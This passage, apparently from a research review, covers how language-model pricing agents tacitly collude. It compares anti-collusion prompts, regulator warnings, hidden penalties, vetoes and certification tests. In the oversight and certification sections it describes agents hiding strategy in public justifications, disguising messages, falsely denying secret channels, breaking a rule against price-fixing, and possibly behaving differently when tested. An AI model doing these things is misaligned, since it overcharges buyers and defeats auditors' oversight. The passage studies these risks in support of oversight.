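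Implanting a legal thought in an agent's reasoning would be a good way to test whether it affects the agent's prices. A researcher could rewind a run, insert a sentence noting that holding prices up together may be unlawful, and see whether the next price falls. Fish and colleagues implanted only sentences about price wars and undercutting.

### Whether lawful restraint is a failure of alignment

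There is a good case that the model is working as it should. The seller asked for long-run profit and got it lawfully. A human manager who kept her price up because she expected her rival to match any cut would break no rule, and might be rewarded for it. An agent that gave up profit for the buyers' sake would be overriding the seller on a question of economic policy that courts and legislatures have debated for decades. It would also put the seller at a disadvantage against competitors whose agents did not do the same.

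This case depends partly on restraint serving the principal, which it does only sometimes. When Fish and colleagues paired the two prompts, the agent with the profit prompt charged more and its rival with the sales prompt earned more. Prices above the monopoly level hurt buyers and both sellers. A seller could also be investigated, even if it would win in court. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warning companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

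Some principals may not want high prices. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who asks the model in advance whether it will lead him into collusion. They asked ChatGPT-4 this in October 2024, and it replied that it would not help him collude or form a cartel, and that setting prices in collaboration with competitors was illegal in many places. The answer is correct about agreements, but the merchant would probably take it as a promise about prices. If he wanted to price competitively and two such agents then settled at 1.69, his agent would have failed him without breaking any law.

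The main reply to the argument from lawfulness is that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because humans find it hard to sustain. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues argue that AI agents remove this difficulty, so it is a category error to give a machine the latitude we give an executive.

This is a fair reading of *Brooke Group*, but it leaves out Turner's argument. Courts would still have to separate unlawful restraint from ordinary anticipation of a rival's response, however easy restraint became. The premise that AI makes tacit collusion easy also holds better in some markets than in others. Keppo and colleagues found prices 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. When they set language models against simple learning algorithms, prices stayed near the competitive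 level. Lee's four Claude sellers did much better, so having four sellers does not guarantee competitive prices. Still, the evidence is strongest for two or three similar agents.

Where the premise holds, it supports changing the law or testing agents before firms use them, as Riemer and colleagues propose. It does not show that a model that follows both its instructions and today's law is misaligned with its principal. On that narrower question, the argument from lawfulness seems right to me only in the sense that the agent did what the seller asked.

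Developers who also expect a model to avoid harming outsiders face the harder question of what it should charge instead of the monopoly price. That price harms buyers more than it benefits sellers, even if nobody broke a rule. Breyer doubted that a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' probable reactions. Such an order is easier to give to a model than to a manager. Keppo and colleagues' agents lowered their prices to 1.47 when told to consider only the current round. But a seller that profits from the higher price has little reason to give that instruction.

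## Telling an agent not to collude

The task of setting prices does not itself prompt an agent to consider the law. The seller using the agent can do so with an anti-collusion instruction, which is text in the prompt that forbids collusion or warns of antitrust enforcement. An experiment by Fish and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to work. GPT-4 charged less when the prompt mentioned that lower prices lead to more sales, although it already had this information. If models also have knowledge of collusion but don't apply it when setting prices, an instruction that names collusion should lower prices, with the largest effect in the models that have the most knowledge.

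### A small model that charged more

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter model that charged 1.669 by default and added a sentence to its profit prompt. The sentence said it was also "imperative" to avoid both intentional and tacit collusion and so maintain a competitive market. The average price rose to 1.900, which is higher than the 1.782 the model charged when told outright to collude.

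When Riemer and colleagues added a summary of Wikipedia's account of cartels, the price rose to 2.068. When they instead warned that fines could be catastrophic for the business, the price was 1.957.

The profit gain Δ moved the other way, falling from 0.44 with the default prompt to 0.19 with the instruction and 0.01 with the cartel summary. Riemer and colleagues call this a red herring, because the sellers lost profit to bad pricing, not competition. With the cartel summary, each seller sold about 29 units per round, compared with 47 at the competitive price and 36 under a perfect cartel. The sellers earned roughly the competitive profit, but from fewer buyers, who paid about 40% more.

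Average prices varied widely between runs. The reported confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 under the instruction, compared with 0.15 under the default prompt. If both sellers had held steady at 1.900, Δ would have been nearly 1, so some of the 20 runs probably had prices far above the monopoly level, while others may have been fairly competitive.

The model may be bad at turning instructions into prices. When Riemer and colleagues told it to maximize demand, it charged 1.839 and sold fewer units than when told to maximize profit. As a monopolist, it earned 72% of the best possible profit when told to maximize profit and 88% when told to maximize demand. When they disguised the task as algebra, with price called X and profit called Y, two copies charged 2.829, just under the ceiling of 2.89 stated in the prompt. The model seems to price sensibly only when the prompt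 uses familiar business words, and adding a paragraph about cartels may disrupt its pricing.

Confusion fits the results better than the possibility that the sellers learned how to collude from the summary. The summary does list what a cartel must do, including monitoring its members and punishing those who cheat. But a pair that had followed these steps well should have earned more than the competitive profit, and these sellers did not.

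### The same words in a stronger model

Riemer and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4, which charged 1.554 by default, about 5% above the competitive price. With the instruction, it charged 1.474, within a tenth of a cent of the competitive price. Adding the cartel summary or the warning about fines made no further difference.

This is the best evidence that an anti-collusion instruction works better in a stronger model, because the wording and the market were the same. It also suggests that GPT-5.4 already knew enough to follow the instruction, because a single sentence removed the whole markup and adding a definition of a cartel had no further effect. But the price was already at the competitive level, so a definition had little left to improve.

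The experiment's starting prices weaken the result. The agents again began within 0.05 of the competitive price, so an agent could have avoided collusion by staying near the first prices it saw, without working out the competitive price. If both agents had copied one of those opening prices for all 300 rounds, the average over 20 runs would have been about 1.473, with a confidence interval of roughly ±0.013, close to the reported ±0.015.

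Keeping the price unchanged might be a reasonable way to follow the instruction in a market that starts out competitive. But a real seller would probably give its agent a price history from a market that had never been perfectly competitive. If prices had been too high for years, an agent that avoided collusion by leaving them unchanged would not help buyers. Starting GPT-5.4 at a price of 1.80 with the same instruction would show whether it can bring the price down.

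### A price near cost

Keppo and colleagues told agents running on GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, to avoid tacit collusion, but didn't explain how. Without the instruction, two patient agents settled at a price of 2.312, 57% above the competitive price. With it, they settled at 1.044, 29% below the competitive price and only slightly above the cost of 1.

The first of these prices, 2.312, is oddly high, at 20% above the monopoly price. Two sellers that both kept this price would each earn 23.9, for a Δ of only 0.14. Part of the fall in price would therefore have raised the sellers' profits, so the instruction corrected a pricing mistake as well as any collusion.

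The second price, 1.044, is too low. At that price, each seller earns about 2.2 per round, a tenth of the competitive profit. Either one could raise its price to about 1.33 and earn about 7.8 in that same round, even if its rival stayed at 1.044. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated the instruction as a request to charge as little as it could without losing money. It did not treat it as a request to act independently, because a seller maximizing its own profit would not stay at 1.044.

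When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to care only about the current round, with no mention of collusion, two copies settled at 1.046. Telling the model not to collude had practically the same effect. Either instruction removed its reason not to undercut, and it fell back on its idea of a competitive price. That idea was wrong for this market because it fits one where every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, and here the products differ.

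The outcome also depended on what the agents could see. In another version, one of the two agents couldn't see its rival's past prices. That pair charged 2.087 without the instruction and 1.444 with it, only 2% below the competitive price. An agent that can't see its rival's price can't keep undercutting it, which may be why prices stopped falling sooner.

Buyers benefit from a price near cost, with a surplus of about 113 at 1.044 compared with 71.5 at the competitive price. But sellers with rent and wages to pay could not stay in business on that margin for long, and any that closed would leave buyers with less competition. The test is small, with five runs of each version, although an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

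### Warnings and watchers

An instruction can also mention enforcement without telling the agent what to do. Riemer and colleagues told their 7-billion-parameter model that the government was monitoring it for collusion. The price was 1.669 without a notice, 1.619 when the notice mentioned the agent's behaviour, 1.716 when it mentioned the agent's thoughts, and 1.566 when it mentioned both. The notice about both roughly halved the markup, a larger reduction than the direct prohibition produced. But these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the notices had no consistent effect.

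In a variation where the prompt praised cooperation with the competitor, a notice that the government was monitoring the agents' thoughts raised the price from 1.660 to 1.764. Another model judged from the agents' reasoning whether they were colluding, and its judgments hardly changed, so a government reading that reasoning would have missed the difference.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the newer and much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 to compare a warning with two measures that changed the market itself. Garra reused Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and sales prompt, running each seven times for every measure. The warning said that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices "may trigger intervention or penalties", but no penalties followed.

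With the profit prompt, the warning lowered the price from 1.730 to 1.582, which removed a little over half of the markup. Six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With the sales prompt, the price had been below the competitive level at 1.398, and the warning raised it to 1.453. An agent that took the warning as a hint to price normally might lower its price in the first case and raise it in the second. But with so few runs, the second change could easily be noise.

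Garra points out that the price gap between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant after the warning. This is weak evidence that the gap closed, because seven runs per prompt could miss a real difference and the prices were still 0.13 apart.

The agents' written plans may have changed less than the prices. Garra counts 503 sentences about price wars with the warning and 1,610 without, and infers that the warning made agents think less about price wars. But the 503 sentences seem to come from 14 runs and the 1,610 from 42, which would be about 36 per run with the warning and 38 without. Agents given both the warning and the profit prompt still wrote about stable, profitable equilibria and their competitor's commitment to them.

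### Penalties that the agents had to discover

Garra's second measure was a financial penalty, with no message to the agents. It draws on the economist Joseph Harrington's distinction between fixed fines and damages that grow with the overcharge. Each round, a formula estimated how likely a regulator would be to notice the sellers' prices, based mainly on how far the average price over the last 25 rounds was above the competitive level. Each seller lost that probability multiplied by a running total of its overcharges, in which older overcharges gradually counted for less.

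If both sellers hold their price at 1.730, the formula settles at a detection probability of about 0.31 and a running total of about 16.5, so each seller loses 5.2 of its 31.2 profit. The agents saw only the lower profit, never the formula. A search of their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear sign that any of them suspected a regulator.

The price with the profit prompt nevertheless fell to 1.508, about 2% above the competitive level. So the penalty lowered prices more than a written warning did, even though the agents did not recognize it as a penalty. Collusion was still profitable, since a seller at 1.730 keeps 26.0 after the deduction, more than the 22.3 it would earn at the competitive price. By the same arithmetic, a well-coordinated pair would have earned the most at about 1.65. The agents may have set lower prices than that because the running total takes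 time to build up. An agent that kept its price high would have seen its profit shrink round after round for no visible reason, which would encourage it to try something else.

Riemer and colleagues had much less success with fines. They used another copy of their 7-billion-parameter model as the regulator and told it to bring prices down while fining the sellers as little as possible. The fines took about 4% of profit, close to the share Garra's formula took under the profit prompt in the last 50 rounds, but the price fell only from 1.669 to 1.641. Across six comparisons, with two or three sellers and three prompts, the average price fell in three and rose in three. Sellers can learn from a fine only if it depends predictably on their prices, and a small model that sets prices erratically may set fines the same way.

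Garra's third measure was a new seller, run by a simple program that chose a random price close to the old competitive price of 1.473. A third product takes customers from the other two, so the competitive price for the two language models fell to 1.389. With the profit prompt, the models charged 1.325, and no run with either prompt ended above the new competitive level. This measure had the strongest effect of the three, but using it in practice requires somebody to run a real competing business. The program also couldn't join a price agreement, because it never responded to anyone's prices.

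### A written rule and an enforced one

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) more directly compared a rule that agents only read with one that has consequences. They used Lin and colleagues' market, in which two firms choose quantities of two products and can collude by dividing the products between them. They tested six pairings, three between copies of the same model and three between different models, and ran 90 games under each of three conditions.

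The first condition had no rule. In the second, the prompt included a fixed written ban on collusion. The third had a public rulebook that listed the possible sanctions, the evidence that would trigger them and how a firm could return to good standing. One program turned the firms' output figures into cases, and another applied the listed sanctions and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the quantities the firms chose.

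Severe collusion occurred in 45 games (half) without a rule and in 5 games (5.6%) with enforcement. The average collusion tier fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written prohibition alone did not reliably reduce collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions do not restrain a model under pressure to optimize.

That conclusion is too broad, because the instructions to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini had no enforcement behind them and still removed the whole markup. The difference may come from the form of collusion, since a prohibition can't help if the model doesn't see that it applies. An agent told to "avoid collusion" can easily connect that instruction to its own high price. But a firm that makes only the product it can produce more cheaply may seem merely efficient, and Lin and colleagues' original prompt had even said that making none of a product might be justified.

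The enforced condition also combined sanctions with access to a detailed public account of which outcomes counted as evidence of collusion, so some of the improvement may have come from the account. An experiment that published the rulebook but never applied it could separate the two effects. The tiers describe how the firms divided the market, so they don't measure how much less buyers paid.

### Knowledge that a sentence can switch on

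The table puts the results together. Prices are comparable in every row except the last two, which give collusion tiers.

| Model | Instruction or measure | Before | After | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Avoid collusion | 1.669 | 1.900 | 1.473 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Avoid collusion, with cartel summary | 1.669 | 2.068 | 1.473 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Notice that behaviour and thoughts are monitored | 1.669 | 1.566 | 1.473 |
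| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Fines set by another copy | 1.669 | 1.641 | 1.473 |
| GPT-5.4 | Avoid collusion | 1.554 | 1.474 | 1.473 |
| GPT-5-mini | Avoid tacit collusion | 2.312 | 1.044 | 1.473 |
| GPT-5-mini, one seller unable to see its rival's prices | Avoid tacit collusion | 2.087 | 1.444 | 1.473 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | Warning about a regulator | 1.730 | 1.582 | 1.473 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, sales prompt | Warning about a regulator | 1.398 | 1.453 | 1.473 |
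| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | Hidden expected damages | 1.730 | 1.508 | 1.473 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | Random new seller | 1.730 | 1.325 | 1.389 with the new seller |
| Six pairings in a quantity market | Written prohibition | tier 3.1 | no reliable change | – |
| Six pairings in a quantity market | Enforced rulebook | tier 3.1 | tier 1.8 | – |

One sentence was enough to end the high prices set by both OpenAI models, although nobody taught them a new pricing method between the two conditions or told them the competitive price. They evidently already had the knowledge they needed but did not use it by default. The 7-billion-parameter model either lacked that knowledge or could not act on it. No wording brought it to the competitive price, though Riemer and colleagues came close by altering its internal activations.

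It is less clear that the sentence activated any knowledge of *law*. The instructions that worked best forbade tacit collusion, which is generally lawful. Riemer and colleagues' version also named a competitive market as the goal. A model could follow these instructions if it knew some economics but nothing about the Sherman Act. Garra's warning mentioned an antitrust regulator, but it also covered conduct that American law allows.

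An instruction to obey antitrust law would be a better test of legal knowledge, but buyers might get lower prices from a model that understood the law less accurately. A model with a vague idea that high prices are illegal might cut its price, while one that understood the law well might leave it at 1.80.

These tests also put little pressure on the agent to break the instruction. GPT-5-mini followed it even while earning almost nothing, whereas Claude Fable 5 broke its own rule against price-fixing after repeated undercutting had cost it money. But no manager threatened to shut GPT-5-mini down for low profits, as the CEO did in Agrawal and colleagues' auction. A seller's real prompt could easily contain both a ban on collusion and a demanding profit target, and these experiments don't show which one an agent would follow if it couldn't do both.

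### Why a seller would leave it out

The sellers in these experiments earned less when their agents obeyed the instruction not to collude. GPT-5.4's average profit fell by about 9%. For GPT-5-mini, the price drop from 2.312 to 1.044 would cost a seller about 91% of its profit if both prices held steady. Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and that an enforcer may be unable to check whether they did.

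A seller that added the instruction when its rival had not could do even worse than the rival. Suppose its agent charges 1.044 and the rival responds with its own most profitable price, about 1.33. The first seller would serve three quarters of all buyers and earn about 3.3, while the rival would earn 7.8 from the fewer customers it attracted. Even a seller that wanted a competitive market would therefore have reason not to add the instruction until its rival did.

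Legal risk is the main reason to add the instruction anyway. If a court later looks for anticompetitive intent, a prompt that forbids collusion is useful evidence for the defence, whatever the agent charged. But the prompt may do little to protect buyers. The 7-billion-parameter model was told not to collude, and its average price was still 29% above the competitive level. A seller thinking only of its legal position would want wording that looks strict to a judge but doesn't affect the price, and an instruction to comply with all applicable competition law might meet both conditions.

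## What oversight changes in prices and in words

A seller can forbid collusion in its agent's prompt and still overcharge buyers, so a regulator might prefer to watch the agent while it sets prices. The agent could respond by lowering its price, or by keeping the price and changing what it writes about it. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, sellers under oversight traded at lower prices, but some also disguised their messages. A regulator that can step in between rounds should influence agents more than a notice of monitoring, which had no consistent effect on Riemer and colleagues' small model.

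### Logging, revision and veto

Anto and Vazquez tested three forms of this kind of oversight in a repeated market with two sellers: passive logging, which only records what the agent does; one-shot revision, which gives it one chance to change its price; and a hard veto, which blocks the price. They ran all three on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Chat V3 and GPT-5.4 mini, and read the agents' notes to see how each interpreted the regulator's price cap.

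| Model | Effect on price | How its notes treated the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The veto brought it to the competitive level | As its own discovery about the market |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | Revision took it past the competitive level | As a target to overshoot |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Above the competitive level in every mode | As a wall to stay just under |

On Anto and Vazquez's index of supracompetitive pricing, a veto has an estimated effect of −0.89 and a revision has one of −0.46. The ranking of the modes reverses from one model to another, so these two estimates alone don't justify choosing the veto everywhere. GPT-5.4 mini is the newest of the three models and the only one whose prices no mode brought down to the competitive level. This is weak evidence about capability, because GPT-5.4 mini is a small model and the three come from different developers.

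Anto and Vazquez call an agent's interpretation of the cap its "theory of the rule". With its theory, GPT-5.4 mini could obey a regulator while buyers still overpaid. In the two-seller market solved earlier, sellers that both charged 1.69 under a cap of 1.70 would comply, but their price would be 15% above the competitive level, and each would collect 68% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel brings. If the cap were 1.473, pricing just below it would lead to a nearly competitive price. GPT-5.4 mini's result may therefore depend as much on the level of the cap as on the model. In a real market, the regulator would have to estimate the competitive price before it could choose a good cap.

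A cap also gives the agent a number, and language models tend to copy numbers from their prompts. Tran and Yu added a reference price to the prompts of 19 versions of Qwen3-0.6B that they had trained to set prices. Twelve then held the reference price instead of the one they had learned.

Claude Sonnet 4's notes don't show what the model would do once the regulator was gone. It might keep charging the competitive price if it really regarded that price as its own discovery, or its price might drift back up. Lifting the regulator's veto halfway through a run would show which happens.

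### Private notes, public justifications and a flag

Anto and Vazquez also compared three channels in which an agent could describe its pricing: its private notes, a public justification, and a structured flag for disclosing its own conduct. They distinguish two ways these channels can mislead an auditor. In cosmetic compliance, the public justification hides strategic content that the private notes contain. For example, an agent might note privately that its rival will follow a price of 1.80, then write publicly that 1.80 reflects strong demand. An auditor can detect this by comparing the two texts. The comparison does not help in the second case, where the private notes do not reveal the strategy either.

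Across the three models, the flag was the clearest channel. One likely reason is that a fixed question leaves little room for euphemisms such as the "market stabilization" that Fable 5 considered offering a competitor. But no single channel reliably showed how an agent understood the rule. Anto and Vazquez attribute this to the agent writing in every channel for its own purposes rather than for an auditor.

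The flag may also become less reliable once decisions depend on it. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an overseer who scores an agent's reports for accuracy and also uses them to decide what to approve. They show that any approval rule that is not a straight-line function of the report gives the agent a reason to misreport, and that the overseer's best rule is always of this kind.

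A rule with a cut-off is the simplest example. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that an investigation would find its pricing coordinated. The overseer asks the agent for this probability and fines it the square of the difference between its report and the finding (1 for coordinated, 0 otherwise). Reporting 0.6 minimises the expected fine, but reporting 0.49 raises it by only 0.11², or about 0.012. If the overseer approves every agent that reports less than 0.5, the agent gains by misreporting whenever approval is worth more than 0.012 to it.

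Actual models respond less predictably to such incentives. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, a penalty for accepting a secret channel made false denials more common in GPT-5.6 Sol and less common in GPT-5.5.

Text that expresses concern about collusion is not good evidence of competition either. According to Stanford Law School's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*, communication between the agents in Neves and Bussmann's simulations amplified some behaviours, including mimicking concerns about collusion.

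Recent work by Tran and Yu, Lee and Park, and Riemer and colleagues suggests that what pricing agents write does not reliably match how they price. An auditor who relied on text could also miss a measure that worked, such as Garra's hidden damages, which lowered prices without leaving a clear trace in the agents' plans. The auditor has to measure prices directly to find out what buyers pay.

### Clean language beside a high price

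Suppose a seller holds its price at 1.80 and its agent writes only that demand is strong. The agent may be concealing a plan to keep a rival from undercutting the seller. It may believe its explanation and be wrong. Or the explanation may be true, and the seller may be acting lawfully.

An innocent explanation for high prices could plausibly be true. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies firms that repeatedly fit a demand model to their own prices and sales, then charge whatever price the model predicts will earn the most. The demand model leaves out competitors' prices, yet the firms can still end up charging more than the competitive price.

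The two-seller market shows one way this could happen. If both prices have always moved together, a seller's records show how its sales fall when both sellers charge more, but not how many buyers it would lose to a cheaper rival. Based on those records, the most profitable price appears to be 1.925, the monopoly price. An agent that set its price this way could truthfully write that it was responding to demand and had not considered its rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues) likewise argues that prices can approach the monopoly level when neither seller's strategy contains an explicit threat.

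An agent can also give a wrong account of its own behavior without hiding anything. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, DeepSeek V4 Pro received a warning for trading without a permit. It reasoned that it had to fix the missing certification, but it never used the tools to do so and ran up substantial fines. GPT-5.6 Sol applied for the missing credential and confirmed the approval before it reopened its US listings. Neither case involved collusion, but DeepSeek's reasoning would have reassured an auditor who didn't check what it did next.

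Two tests could help distinguish the explanations. An auditor could vary who the agent thinks will read its account and see whether the account changes while the price stays the same. The auditor could also vary the factor the agent cites as its reason. If the agent attributes its price to demand, the auditor could weaken demand in a copy of the market while holding the rival's price at 1.80, then restore demand and lower the rival's price instead, to see which change affects the agent's price.

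| Explanation | Does the account change with the reader? | Does the stated reason predict the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Yes | No |
| Sincere misdescription | No | No |
| True account of lawful conduct | No | Yes |

The tests can fail if an agent conceals its strategy from every reader, because it will look sincerely mistaken. Only evidence from inside the model, like Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5, might reveal the concealment. Lee and Park propose a similar probe that uses hypothetical moves by competitors, but they warn that an agent may adapt its reasoning once it detects the probe.

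Ordinary price records are a poor substitute for these tests. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4's price followed its rival's last price, and they read this as consistent with reward and punishment. Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, that only the current period counted, which removed any reason to punish a rival. Its price still followed its rival's last price about twice as closely as GPT-4's had.

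The remedy depends on the cause of the overcharge, as Tran and Yu point out. A seller whose demand model leaves out its rival may only need a better model, while a seller whose agent hides its strategy probably needs a different agent. But a regulator can act on an overcharge before knowing its cause. Keppo and colleagues note that enforcement against tacit collusion among humans also targets conduct rather than thinking.

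### Certifying agents by the prices they set

A regulator could also test how an agent sets prices before a seller uses it. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* argues more generally that a developer's published principles don't reveal how a system trades them off against payoffs, so evaluators should also observe its choices in the games economists use to study people, including repeated duopoly games.

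*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes a certificate for agents that make market decisions. Riemer and colleagues would presume that a firm using a reasoning agent intends to collude, and would require the firm to show, from the agent's behaviour, that it does not undermine competition. They leave the full design to others but set some conditions:

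- The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot optimise a model for them.
- Examiners judge the agent by the prices and profits it achieves, and ignore its stated intent.
- The agent faces copies of itself as well as known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate covers one prompt template. Extra instructions or further training void it.

Examiners need to check both prices and profits, because the 7-billion-parameter model that overcharged buyers after reading about cartels would have passed a test of profit alone. Riemer and colleagues therefore also require rational pricing near the competitive level. GPT-5-mini, which priced near cost, would fail that condition.

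Garra's results support tying the certificate to a prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 ended above the competitive price in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and 29% with the sales prompt, so changing a few lines of text could change whether it passed. But sellers revise their prompts often, and a certificate that lapsed with every revision would be expensive to maintain. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge this tension and hope it will be possible to certify one model for many uses.

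Simulated markets may be too simple to predict real ones. In response to this concern, Riemer and colleagues argue that real markets may make collusion easier, because competitors often stay the same and demand follows predictable seasons. This is plausible for some markets. But Keppo and colleagues' agents lost most of their markup as the number of sellers grew from three to five, so an agent that fails a test in a small market might do little harm in a crowded one. A test could also be too lenient if it starts near the competitive price, as GPT-5.4's test did.

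An agent can also pass a pricing test without competing. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents*, warn that an agent can score well on outcome metrics while behaving wrongly, and study this failure in a simulator with two hotels. Tran and Yu's model that always charged cost plus half a unit is an example, since its price was close enough to the competitive price of 1.473 to pass a reasonable test. When they multiplied all the money amounts by ten, the model still added only half a unit, and charged about 10.50 when the competitive price was 14.73. Where buyers see the products as nearly identical, the competitive price is close to cost, so the same rule would overcharge them. Examiners could catch such rules by varying costs, demand and currency.

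A model that recognises the test is harder to catch, because it could price competitively during the test and collude afterwards. Riemer and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's 2015 diesel scandal. They expect that the model's answers and reasoning might not reveal that it had recognised the test, so they suggest looking for signs of recognition in its internal activity. An examiner would need the developer's cooperation to do this with a proprietary model.

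Certification would also take many runs. An examiner would need about 100 runs to estimate the 7-billion-parameter model's average price to within 0.03 with 95% confidence under its default prompt, and about 700 under the anti-collusion instruction, where prices varied more. Forced price cuts are harder to test because the two copies of a market should behave identically until the cut. In Tran and Yu's checks, copies of models on their own server gave the same answer in 94 to 98% of calls, but copies reached through OpenAI's interface agreed in only 23 to 45%. This disagreement doesn't bias the result, but it adds noise, so the examiner would need still more runs.

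Others argue that existing law is sufficient, since authorities can already examine price patterns and market structure. Riemer and colleagues answer that many markets have high prices for reasons unrelated to collusion, so these methods will miss some collusion and penalise some lawful conduct. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that current antitrust law can cover tacit collusion by algorithms, because the assumptions that justify tolerating it among humans do not apply to them. If courts accepted this theory, firms would have a strong reason to test their agents even if no regulator required it.

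The presumption of intent is the weakest part of the certification proposal. With the sales prompt, Garra's agents charged less than the competitive price on average, and Keppo and colleagues' five agents charged barely more than it, so using a reasoning agent is poor evidence that a firm means to collude. Regulators can make testing mandatory without presuming intent, as they can with crash tests for cars.

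Riemer and colleagues also doubt that monitoring after deployment could replace certification, because tacit collusion may leave no evidence of coordination. Prices can still be observed, however, and Lee and Park suggest screening for signs such as margins that rise with market concentration. This requires data on the whole market and may not identify the agent responsible. An authority could use such a screen to decide which certified agents to retest with the prompts and price histories that their sellers actually use.

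## What safety training itself changes

The certificate proposed in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* would lapse if a seller trained its agent further, because training can change how an agent sets prices. The safety training that developers already give their models might also change how they set prices. The experiments described so far can't show whether it does, because they compared prompts, markets, forms of oversight or whole models, but never the same model with and without safety training.

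### Training a model to refuse

Developers teach refusal in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests $x$ together with the answers $y$ they want, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make those answers more likely. Training minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th word of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the request is to draft a price-fixing email and the answer is a polite refusal, the refusal becomes more probable, for that request and usually for similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them on the basis of human ratings or written rules, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

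A newer method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) train pricing agents with a method they describe as close to deliberative alignment.

Refusal training works on answers that someone can judge by reading them. An email asking a competitor not to sell below $2.15 is clearly wrong from its wording. A price is much harder to judge. Each of Riemer and colleagues' agents had to end its answer with a single number. A price of 1.80 is 22% above the competitive level if a unit costs 1, as in their market, but it is the competitive price if a unit costs about 1.38 and nothing else changes. A rater would need to know the cost and the demand formula to tell the two cases apart.

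Even then, the rater could not tell which answer to penalise, because each price is lawful on its own and the harm comes from a long series of prices set by two agents. Lu and colleagues similarly argue that human feedback in general works well when one person rates one assistant, but may offer little guidance when the result depends on other agents' incentives.

### Obeying the law and serving the seller

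Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to take illegal actions itself. They also tell it not to pursue goals, such as enforcing the law or morality, that go beyond its instructions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should treat the business that deploys it like an employer and follow its reasonable instructions unless they raise serious ethical or legal concerns. It also tells Claude to follow relevant laws and not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests.

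Both documents clearly rule out a cartel, which is illegal and harms third parties, but neither is clear about a lawful price of 1.80. Under OpenAI's rules, an agent that lowered its price for the buyers' sake would come close to pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic's rule about third parties could cover buyers, but a buyer is also a bit like the other side in a negotiation, and people don't usually say that a shop harms its customers by charging more than it has to. An agent trained on either document could reasonably conclude that its duty is to the seller.

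Some models keep the seller profitable even when told not to. Riemer and colleagues told their 7-billion-parameter model to minimise the average market price, and two copies still charged 1.318, well above the cost of 1. Told to minimise profit, they charged 1.284 on average and still made a small profit. But in an algebra version of the same task, where the prompt didn't mention business, the copies chose 0.603 and each lost about 31 per round. The model could evidently follow the instruction in that setting. Its failure to do so as a seller may come from training to be helpful, or from the large amount of text in its training data about businesses that try to make money.

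### Several differences at once

By default, GPT-5.4 charged less than the 7-billion-parameter model in Riemer and colleagues' market. Its safety training could explain the difference, but so could the fact that it is more capable and probably knows more law. Lee and Park's results suggest that safety training has the opposite effect, since the proprietary models among the nine they tested, which have probably had the most safety training, earned the most.

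Changing only the model in an experiment doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. When Garra repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model's price moved by 7.7% of a change in its rival's last price with the profit prompt and 16.5% with the sales prompt. GPT-4, by contrast, had followed its rival more closely with the profit prompt. The choice of model clearly mattered, but the comparison doesn't show which of the models' many differences was responsible.

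If capability, legal knowledge and safety training all increase together from one release of a model to the next, comparing releases can't show whether training offsets capability. Suppose that successive releases all charge 1.65. Capability and training might both have no effect, or greater capability might have raised the price by 0.20 while better training lowered it by 0.20. Testing more releases wouldn't distinguish between these explanations as long as all three keep increasing together.

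Fine-tuning a commercial model has the same problem, because the model has already had safety training. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two versions they had fine-tuned a dilemma in which a self-driving car must sacrifice either its passenger or ten pedestrians. All three models always answered that the car should save the pedestrians, as did about three quarters of people. Lu and colleagues say they can't tell whether the fine-tuned versions' answer came from the fine-tuning or from OpenAI's earlier training.

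They also found that fine-tuning on economic games made GPT-4o harder to trick into harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The training examples were about payoffs and contained no harmful requests. A better score on a safety test therefore doesn't prove that a model has had more safety training, which makes it even harder to rank models by how much they have had.

### The comparison that would separate them

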